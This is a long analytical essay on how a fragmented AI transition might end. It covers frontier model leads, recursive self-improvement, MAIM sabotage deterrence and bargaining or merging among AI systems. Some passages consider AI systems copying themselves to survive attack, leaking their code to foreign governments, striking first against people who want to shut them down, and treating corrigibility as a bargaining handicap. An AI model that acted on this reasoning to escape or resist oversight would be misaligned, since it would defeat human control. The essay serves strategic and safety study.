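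One power could still come to dominate gradually, without a sudden breakthrough. If larger powers grow faster, a small lead can compound until the leader overwhelms everyone else. Human empires and companies eventually lose the benefits of size because their members pursue their own interests and communicate badly. AI systems made of many cooperating copies might have much less trouble with this, and so keep growing for longer.

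The main reply is that rivals can anticipate this and unite. A leader with 40 units of power is stronger than any one of three rivals with 20 each, but weaker than all three together. Human players in multiplayer strategy games often ally against whoever is ahead, and coalitions checked the strongest European states in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. If returns to size diminish, such alliances could produce a long stalemate between coalitions of roughly equal strength.

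A coalition must act before the leader outgrows it, though. If the leader's power grows by 10 percent a month and the others' by 8 percent, the leader passes their combined total in just under two years. Governments may need that long to agree that there is a problem. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how competition over AI between nuclear states might end, notes that foreign governments took two years to inspect the secret Soviet biological weapons programme after a defector described it. The leader could also use the time to buy off one member of the coalition. The coalition argument is therefore weak when the leader's growth is fast or secret.

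### How large are the leads now?

AI models now hold the lead for shorter periods. Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

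That count is by model, so it includes cases in which a company replaced its own top-ranked model. Globaia's dashboard, which uses the same index, shows 12 changes when only those between companies are counted. Even by that count, no company has held first place for long.

The most recent releases fit the same pattern. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of one another. Their results are close, and which model leads depends on the test. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. But Anthropic's own results put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on a test of automation, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work.

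Gaps between the frontier and the models behind it are longer. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

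The relevant lead therefore depends on who counts as a power. Three American companies may be days or weeks apart, and none is likely to overpower the other two in that time. If Washington took control of all three, its lead over Beijing would be closer to seven months. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader wins with a seven-month lag unless an attack takes more than seven months to prepare. Lag in that model means the time between the creation of two systems able to fight for power. Test scores for released AI systems are only a rough proxy for it, and they leave out any system that a company or government keeps private.

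### Does AI research already feed on itself?

Short leads could become decisive if AI self-improvement took hold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether this is happening. They describe a loop in which better AI makes research more productive, which leads to more efficient algorithms and then to better AI. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and the supply of chips, stay fixed.

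Whether AI progress accelerates on its own depends on the product of three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers, chips or data.

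Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch capability index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent, which is below that threshold, but they see ample evidence that it has been growing. The 9 percent is a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the true value might be well above or below it.

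The rate of algorithmic progress also gives a way to measure today's leads. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3.5 to 10 a year when all improvements are counted, so efficiency doubles roughly every four to seven months. A developer four months ahead is therefore about one doubling ahead at most, and a country seven months ahead is one or two doublings ahead. Both leads are useful, but far smaller than the 16-fold advantage in the earlier example.

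A faster pace of AI progress does not by itself show that the loop of AI improving AI has closed, because progress has sped up before without leading to runaway growth. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

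Even if the loop passes its threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will speed up some parts of research more than others. Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second process's computing needs almost to zero almost doubles overall efficiency, but progress then stalls until something improves the first. A company that found such a spurt early would pull ahead, but its rivals could catch up while it was stuck, so spurts could keep leads shifting for years.

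The acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become very good at improving algorithms, where they can check results quickly, without becoming equally good at other work. A leader would then have excellent research software but no matching advantage in weapons or diplomacy, so winning the research race would be less likely to lead to world dominance.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips and data for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening at individual firms. It could let a leading company compound its advantage without an explosion in research, though so far investors have financed several leaders at once.

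### The ways out

Fragmentation can end with a single winner, a balance of threats, an agreement or a catastrophe. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* illustrates each with stories about nuclear-armed states. It counts an outcome as multipolar if no state gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the century.

A single winner might emerge from a secret project that stays hidden until other countries can no longer resist. Even if rivals discover the project earlier, they might not stop it. In one story, they underestimate the danger and accept small concessions from the leading state, which uses the extra months to finish.

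A balance of threats could hold if the leading states stay similarly powerful and each can sabotage a rival's project that gets too far ahead. The essay treats this mainly as a way to buy time for a treaty. Opponents of sabotage threats want to buy that time by other means, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

An agreement could create one international project, built in a single complex of data centres under inspection. States might agree to it early, or only after catching one state secretly seeking dominance and forcing it to share. Alternatively, a state that won dominance could give up its advantage and use its AI to grant everyone an equal say. Planners can hardly rely on this, because it would require a government to gain absolute power and then give it up.

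In the catastrophe scenario, a state rushing to win neglects safety and builds a misaligned AI that kills or disempowers everyone. A nuclear war could also end the transition by setting civilisation back decades or more, but survivors would probably face the same choices again later.

The essay also roughly estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for sole control and a one-third chance of an attempt at a multipolar outcome. It puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one quarter for an attempt at sole control and three quarters for a multipolar attempt.

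| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Avoids catastrophe | Ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control | 67% | 17% | 50% |
| A multipolar outcome | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 42% | 58% |

These figures are one writer's guesses. In them, bids for sole control account for 50 of the 58 percentage points of catastrophe risk. If the leading project were twice as likely to seek a multipolar outcome as sole control, and nothing else changed, the total risk would fall to about 42 percent. The two aims also require opposite policies, because a bid for sole control needs secrecy and speed, while an agreement needs inspections and enough openness for rivals to believe them.

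One reader objected that the essay assumes AI will give some state a widely recognised decisive advantage before AI itself endangers everyone. The author replied that the most likely outcome is an AI takeover while states are still competing. That reply is consistent with the 58 percent, but it also means that the contest between states is most likely to end without any state winning it.

### Will whoever gains a decisive advantage use it?

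The essay argues that fragmentation is likely to be short, because several groups are unlikely to each hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without one of them using it to secure its influence over the future. It estimates a chance of about 50 percent that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2031, and argues that the world will probably settle soon afterwards, if not before.

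Much of this is plausible. A state that could disarm its rivals with little retaliation would have a strong reason to do so, especially if it expected to lose the advantage within months. Even if one state held back, the next to gain such an advantage might not. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is a weak counterexample because it may not have been a decisive advantage.

But a power has to know that its advantage is decisive. With the values used earlier, a leader facing severe retaliation attacks only if it is more than 80 percent confident of success. A leader that would win but puts its chances at 70 percent does not attack. With leads as short as today's, a follower might catch up before the leader had enough evidence to be confident enough to attack.

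The argument also covers only what happens after someone gains a decisive advantage, and gives no reason to think anyone will. If defence improves as quickly as attack and returns to research diminish, every lead may remain too small to be decisive. Fragmentation could then last for decades, or turn gradually into deterrence or an agreement without anyone having had the chance to rule alone.

The number of leads matters as well as their size. Suppose each new leader has a 10 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and using it. After 17 changes of lead, there is an 83 percent chance that one of them has done so. If each lead lasts seven weeks, 17 changes take a little over two years. If the chance per leader is 1 percent, the total after 17 changes is only 16 percent, and it reaches 50 percent after 69 changes, or about nine years. So the claim that fragmentation must end soon depends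 on a risk per lead that nobody has measured. That risk was presumably tiny for GPT-4 and its early successors, which could not have disabled anyone's armed forces. It will rise if attacks become quicker to prepare or if AI research begins to sustain its own acceleration.

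## How stable is peace that rests on deterrence?

During a fragmented transition, each AI power has a reason to stop its rivals from pulling ahead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a plan to use that motive to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence first should expect other states to sabotage the project. If every government expects this, none has much to gain by trying.

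Rivals would have two reasons to intervene. A state with sole control of a superintelligence might dominate the others, and a state that lost control of one might destroy everyone, including itself.

The response would start with mild measures and escalate in steps, which would give the target a chance to back down. States would first spy on one another's AI projects, then covertly sabotage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks. If those failed, they could attack data centres and power plants, and finally targets unrelated to AI. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), a review of the debate, adds harsher options, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to ruin electronics across the United States.

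### Is sabotage already the default?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states would threaten sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers already study rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it as part of their job.

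MAIM would add some order to this by having states signal which projects they consider intolerable, agree on how they would escalate, and allow some inspection. They would also avoid hardening their own projects so heavily that rivals panic.

The plan is therefore both a forecast and a recommendation, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. If sabotage is likely to start a war, that is a reason not to recommend it, but states might do it anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of war comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their reply is only partly convincing, because preparing for sabotage can make it more likely. Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes drawing up war plans for stopping a rival's AI development and making China more worried about a race.

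The arrangement keeps the peace only if several things are true:

- States can see one another's projects.
- They can recognise when a project has crossed a line.
- Sabotage stops the project, or delays it for long enough to matter.
- A state that sabotages its rival does not then race ahead itself.
- The target has no hidden reserve project.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a similar list of conditions from studies of military deterrence. It adds that the state making the threat must be willing to act, that the threatened harm must outweigh what the target stands to gain, and that the target must respond to incentives.

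### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a surprise attack. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Strategists call a threat to make an action fail "deterrence by denial", and a threat to make it painful even if it succeeds "deterrence by punishment".

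Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* identifies seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and argues that MAIM lacks or may lack them.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A launch is unmistakable | AI improves gradually |
| Visibility | Sensors detect incoming missiles | States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge them |
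| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Attackers can imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Unknown |
| Effect of the response | Devastation is very likely | The target may rebuild or move its work |
| Control of the technology | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the logic | Governments do not yet share it |

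Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison uses the wrong standard, because prevention does not depend on a state's ability to retaliate after a first strike. They also argue that attribution is unnecessary, since the risk of losing a project deters states regardless of who is responsible for the loss.

The point about retaliation is fair, but the one about attribution is weaker, because MAIM relies on mild sabotage as a warning. A state that cannot tell who sabotaged it does not know whom it has alarmed or what would satisfy them, and it might strike back at the wrong country.

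### Does the threat outweigh the prize?

Suppose A and B again hold 50 units each, and A can spend 5 on a project that would win it everything. A ends with 95 if the project succeeds and 45 if B's sabotage works. Since A keeps 50 if it doesn't try, the project leaves A worse off on average only if sabotage works more than nine times in ten.

If A suspects that B has a secret project, holding back may be worth only 40 to A. Even the certainty of sabotage would then fail to deter A, because trying and failing leaves it with 45. In a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND similarly argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having rivals destroy it.

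MIRI doubts that sabotage can be nearly this reliable. Developers watch training closely and can restart from a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis also describes exercises in which people played out a contest between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

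B could strengthen the threat by adding punishment. If it also inflicts 20 units of damage elsewhere during the project, A ends with 75 when the sabotage fails and 25 when it works. Sabotage then needs to succeed only a little more than half the time to deter A. However, attacks on other targets are more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might choose slower, safer research methods to avoid provoking anyone. If it refused all inspection, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. In the example, sabotage must succeed 90 percent of the time to deter A if the project costs 5 units, but only 60 percent of the time if it costs 20. But if A spends the extra 15 units on protection, sabotage will also succeed less often, so deterrence could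 become stronger or weaker.

### Red lines and hidden projects

The main red line in MAIM is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Hendrycks expects this process to take months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. MIRI thinks it could plausibly move too fast for that. Even if it did not, a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. AI systems already do some AI research, and their share could grow gradually until humans contribute very little.

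It is also hard to set limits on particular abilities. A model that writes better software will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developers did not intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a specific task, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less than they do. New tools can also make a model more capable after its training ends.

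Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the power grid. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if the United States might respond to a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China has a strong reason not to sabotage American AI. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if vague threats work well enough to protect the power grid, they may protect data centres too.

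MIRI also points out that states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but may not know when to carry out the threat until they have those inspections. MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at something outsiders can observe, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. An earlier line would be easier to enforce, but it would hold back advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits.

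Data centres may also become a less useful target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that progress in algorithms and hardware does not depend on large clusters of chips in known locations, so sabotage would do little to stop it. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need between 1,000 and about 8,000 in two years, which would be much easier to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will last for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify.

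### Would states carry out the threat?

Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China sabotages it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of them hold.

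Delaney's figures are one person's guesses, and the remaining 75 percent covers three outcomes. In 30 percent of all cases, China does not expect to lose its power. In 28 percent, it does but fails to cause a long enough delay. In the other 17 percent, China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. The United States might just continue its work at better-protected sites, but these cases also include the most direct routes to war. On Delaney's figures, serious sabotage leads to American restraint about three times out of five.

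A government might not start down this path. Training an AI model is now normal business, while firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so American leaders might mistake a real one for a bluff. They might also refuse to compromise because voters would see compromise as weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

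The saboteur would also have to limit its own AI. Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably accept such limits in return for an American slowdown. That is plausible if China mainly fears that someone will lose control of AI. If it mainly fears American dominance, it would gain more by stopping the American project and finishing its own.

Sabotage might fail and leave a state to choose between war and defeat, which is the problem of preventive attack in Fearon's bargaining model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that nuclear powers would fight preventive wars against each other, citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. But Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

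Good security therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI systems may become so good at finding and fixing software flaws that even skilled state hackers cannot get in. If other covert sabotage also stops working, missiles will be the only threat left. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training a dangerous system there. Delaney accordingly lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favour, but weak security would also help thieves who have no interest in keeping the peace.

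### Fear of losing control

States might hold back even without being threatened if they thought superintelligence was dangerous enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. It assumes that racing reduces safety enough to create a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The outcome depends largely on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, and on how far ahead the leader is.

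If both states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they worry less and are nearly level, both race, because each fears the other will win. At levels of concern in between, both may prefer pausing together to racing, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. When one state is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

A small gap gives a state less reason to sabotage its rival, because the rival is not about to dominate it. But in this model, a small gap also makes racing more tempting. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings and opinion polls as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would favour a pause. Polls do not show what a government would do in secret, though, and the 15 percent risk is an estimate drawn from surveys of researchers.

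Deterrence could also change the kind of AI that states build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state locked in a standoff would want AI systems that police its rivals and push back against them. Training for this might make the systems more inclined to seek power, including power over people. But slower progress would leave more time for safety research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know which effect is larger.

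### Spreading the power to intervene

One proposal for making such a peace more stable would give many states a share in enforcement. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power used for advanced AI into a few monitored sites. It could cut off access for members that broke the rules, and a minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could shut sites down remotely. If one government took control of the organisation, individual states could still attack the sites, which would be far from cities.

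This would help with several of the problems above. Members would not need spies to find the projects, and they could stop a dangerous one without bombing it. The low voting threshold would also prevent a majority from protecting a project that alarmed everyone else.

The more states can act alone, the more likely it is that one will attack by mistake. Suppose each of ten states has a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly deciding that a site is dangerous. If any state can attack alone, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 18 percent a year. If three states must agree and they make mistakes independently, the chance falls below 0.1 percent. In practice, several states might rely on the same faulty intelligence, so requiring agreement would reduce the risk by less than this.

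The proposal also requires the leading states to hand over their most valuable machines before they have seen the system work. A state willing to do that may already be willing to sign a more ordinary treaty. Controlling the large sites would also not be enough to guard against a small hidden cluster.

### When the powers are AI systems

Deterrence between AI systems acting on their own goals would work differently, partly because they can copy themselves. Destroying one data centre may not destroy a system that keeps copies in many places. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the possibility that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, offering to help them dominate the world. Copies make retaliation more credible, because an attacker cannot expect to eliminate its victim, and prevention harder, because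 there is no single project to stop. Deterrence between AI systems might therefore resemble nuclear deterrence more than MAIM.

A stored copy of an AI system cannot run without chips and electricity. Suppose a system needs two working sites to retaliate, and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each one. With 10 sites, the system has a 62 percent chance of keeping at least two. With 30, the chance is about 99 percent. These figures assume that each site survives or fails independently, but identical copies share software flaws, so one cyberattack could disable all of them, and sites on the same power grid could fail together.

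Rivals can see large data centres and power stations and estimate how many copies of an AI those sites could run, but they cannot easily tell what the copies can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI power is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two systems with the same number of chips could differ greatly in strength if one has better algorithms.

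Speed could also make deterrence less stable. The steps in MAIM allow time for diplomacy, but a system that acts within seconds could go through all of them before a government held its first meeting. Speed doesn't necessarily make a crisis worse, because two fast systems could also exchange messages within seconds. The danger is greatest when machines can attack immediately but must wait for human approval to make peace. Researchers have run simulated crises with language models, but the models face no real consequences for escalating.

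Perhaps the hardest problem is knowing what would hurt a rival. Governments usually want to protect their cities, their people and their hold on power, but an AI system might not mind losing most of its copies if one survived to pursue the same goals. It might also be extremely patient. In the original example of deterrence, retaliation leaves A with 30 units. If A can rebuild in a few decades and then hold all 100 units for a million years, its loss is small compared with its gain. To deter such a power, B must be able to do permanent damage or survive as a rival.

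A threat could also be stronger than its maker realises. If A cares about one project above everything else, B might deter A just by threatening that project, but A has good reason to hide this weakness. If attacks come from a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator, as Wildeford and Delaney imagine, the target may not even be able to work out whom to threaten.

### How deterrence does on the four tests

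MAIM handles the danger of a first strike fairly well, at least between states, because striking first does not disarm the victim. A state's hackers and missiles are outside its data centres, so it can still sabotage a rival's AI project after losing its own. This changes if AI systems in those data centres take over hacking and defence, because destroying the data centres then also removes the ability to respond. The same problem could arise between humans and AI. People might want to shut a system down before it becomes too strong to restrain, and the system might want to act first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

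Shifts in power are a greater threat. If A is building a protected site that will be ready next year, B knows that its threat of sabotage will soon stop working and has a reason to attack now. Under MAIM, states are meant to leave their projects exposed to prevent this. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously more so than MAIM without clear red lines. But the hardening would take time, and China might act before it was complete.

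New entrants make deterrence harder to manage. Two states have one relationship to keep stable, while ten have 45. Slowing down the leaders also gives others time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a warning from nuclear history that someone always misses the message. MAIM works only if every important government believes that its rivals will sabotage a dangerous project, and a newcomer may not believe it.

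MAIM may give states more time to check for false alarms than nuclear deterrence does. A government has only minutes to decide whether incoming missiles are real, but rivals would have time to check if automated AI research takes months to produce superintelligence. However, a data centre's owner might mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Weaker states that feared a disarming attack might also automate their nuclear response, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

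Better communication could prevent some of these mistakes. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a wider dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. If a large training run failed without explanation, one government could use the channel to ask whether the other was responsible. But a guilty government could also deny it, so a denial would be of limited use unless investigators could check it.

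## What would a negotiated coexistence among AI systems require?

Deterrence works only while each power believes the other's threat, so a new defence or a faster rival can end the peace. An agreement can deal with such changes in advance, provided the parties can make promises that hold even when breaking them would pay. AI systems negotiating with one another would need to:

1. work out who can make promises, and on whose behalf
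2. estimate how strong each side is
3. agree on a division of resources or aims
4. check one another's goals and commitments
5. bind copies and successors as well as the systems that made the deal
6. provide for later growth and for new powers
7. settle disputes without going back to war.

### Why AI systems might find this easier than people do

States face much the same requirements and often fail to meet them. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems will probably coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for instance by combining their goals and merging into one agent. A more general version of the argument, which does not depend on merging, is that AI developers can try out many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and some of those minds will be much better at cooperating than people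 are. If cooperation gives a group an advantage, competition should favour such minds.

One reply is that a system may do better still by benefiting from cooperation without contributing, as many organisms do. The argument therefore needs some mechanism that makes cooperation mutual. Enforcement could even be harder among AI systems than among people, because a program that breaks a deal might copy itself to another country, while a person has a body that the police can find. Coordination will also probably improve gradually, and present systems cannot merge at all, so the first AI powers may have only slightly better tools than governments have.

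### Who can make a promise?

An AI system's promise is unreliable if somebody else can change the system. Suppose the AI systems of countries A and B agree to divide 100 units 60 to 40, but B's government dislikes the deal and retrains its system to ignore it. To rely on the deal, A would also need the consent of B's government. But if B's system secretly pursues its own goals, a treaty with the government would not restrain the system.

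Human control can therefore obstruct an agreement. Dai points out that a corrigible AI, one that people can shut down or modify, seemingly could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible in the same way. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible systems would lose out to rivals. The people who control a corrigible AI could join the negotiations, but talks would then move at human speed.

A single AI system may run as a million copies. Another system negotiating with it can reasonably treat the copies as one party if their developers update them all together. But if each copy keeps learning from its own work, the other system needs to know whether one copy's promise binds the rest.

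### How strong is each side?

The terms each side will accept depend on what it could get by fighting. In the earlier example, A wins a war with probability 0.6 and each side loses 10 units by fighting, whoever wins, so A expects 50 units from a war and B expects 30.

The two sides don't have to agree exactly on the odds. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, it wants at least 60 units. If B puts A's chance at 0.5, it expects 40 from war and will concede up to 60. They can still settle on 60 to 40, but if they disagreed any more, no split would be acceptable to both. They can disagree by up to 20 percentage points because war would lose them 20 units in total. Wars that destroy little, which might include some cyberattacks, are therefore harder to avoid in this respect.

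### Dividing 100 units

Many splits beat war for both sides, so they need a way to choose one. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If A gets *a* units and B gets *b*, that product is (*a* − 50)(*b* − 30). At 60 to 40, each side gains 10 and the product is 100. At 65 to 35 or 55 to 45, one side gains 15 and the other gains 5, so the product is 75. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore 60 to 40.

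The solution does not depend on the scale each side uses to measure its gains. If B's numbers were all ten times larger, every product would be ten times larger and the same split would still have the largest product. This is useful for AI systems whose goals have no common measure. A rule that maximised the sum of the gains, by contrast, would favour whichever side used the bigger numbers.

But the solution favors whichever side can better endure a war. If B's losses from war were 30 units instead of 10, B would expect only 10 from fighting, and the Nash solution would give A 70 and B 30, even though B's chance of winning had not changed. A would then have a reason to build weapons that only make war worse for B. There is no generally accepted way to separate ordinary bargaining from this kind of extortion.

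One rival to the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides the gains in proportion to the most that each side could gain. Suppose B has no use for more than 45 units. B can then gain at most 15 and A at most 20, so A gets about 61 units, while the Nash solution still gives A 60 and B 40. The difference is small here, but it means that A and B have to agree on a rule before they can use it to divide the gains.

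### Merging instead of dividing

AI systems might also agree on a value merger, in which they build or become one successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. The wiki entry *value handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander, in which an AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien AI wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both agree that the Earth AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as a single system that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

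In Alexander's example, a merger has two advantages over splitting the territory. The successor presents a united front to any third power, and it can use each resource where it is most productive. Suppose there are 50 units of steel and 50 of brass. A unit of steel makes two paperclips or one thumbtack, while a unit of brass makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each metal, they make 75 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks between them. A joint successor makes 100 of each. Trade could achieve the same result, but the AIs would have to negotiate it and trust each other to deliver.

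In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares AIs choosing between trading and merging to two companies facing the same choice. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but then have to manage staff who pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid that problem by building a third AI with the agreed goals and giving it all their information and assets. They would only have to check the new system while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

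### How a weighted average can leave one side with nothing

Dai suggested that the successor should maximise a weighted average of the original goals. This can leave one system with nothing it wants when the two systems want different things made from the same matter. Suppose each of 100 units can become one paperclip or one thumbtack, and the successor maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks. Making 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks scores 36 + 16 = 52, but making only paperclips scores 60, so the successor makes no thumbtacks.

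Every unit is worth more as a paperclip, however many paperclips there already are. With equal weights, every mix scores the same, so the choice is arbitrary. A weighted average works better with steel and brass because the metals suit different purposes, but a small change in the weights can still change the result abruptly. The successor makes 100 of each product when the weight on paperclips is between one third and two thirds, and only paperclips when it is above two thirds.

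The parties could repair this by specifying a fixed split, holding a lottery, or telling the successor to value each extra item less than the one before. The table shows the results for the 100 identical units.

| Instruction to the successor | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks | 100 | 0 |
| Use 60 units for paperclips and 40 for thumbtacks | 60 | 40 |
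| Draw lots, with a 60% chance for paperclips | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| Maximise 0.6 × √paperclips + 0.4 × √thumbtacks | 69 | 31 |

In the last row, the thumbtack AI gets 31 units despite its weight of 0.4. The weight on paperclips would have to be about 0.55 to get a 60–40 mix from that formula. So the two sides should bargain over the outcome they want and then work out which weights produce it.

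A lottery is sometimes the only repair that works, though it looks like the least attractive one because one side ends up with nothing. Suppose each AI is satisfied with at least 60 of the 100 units and places no value on anything less. A 50–50 split is then useless to both, while a fair draw gives each an even chance of complete success. A lottery also avoids a commitment problem if the successor already holds all the assets, because the loser has nothing left to fight with.

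Different beliefs cause another difficulty. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that, when all sides share the same beliefs, an efficient successor can give each side's interests a fixed weight. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this is no longer true when beliefs differ. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new energy source will work and B thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They could agree to split 100 units 70-30 in A's favor if it works and 50-50 if it doesn't. A then expects 66 units and B expects 46, so both prefer this to a guaranteed 60-40 split. Such an agreement amounts to a bet in which the side that predicts better gains more influence over the successor.

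### Promises between programs

AI powers that keep their assets separate need some other way to make promises binding. Suppose A and B face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each must decide, once and at the same moment, whether to disarm. If both disarm, each ends with 50 units. If both arm, each ends with 30. If only one arms, it ends with 70 and the other with 10. Arming is better for each side whatever the other does, so both arm and end with 30 instead of 50.

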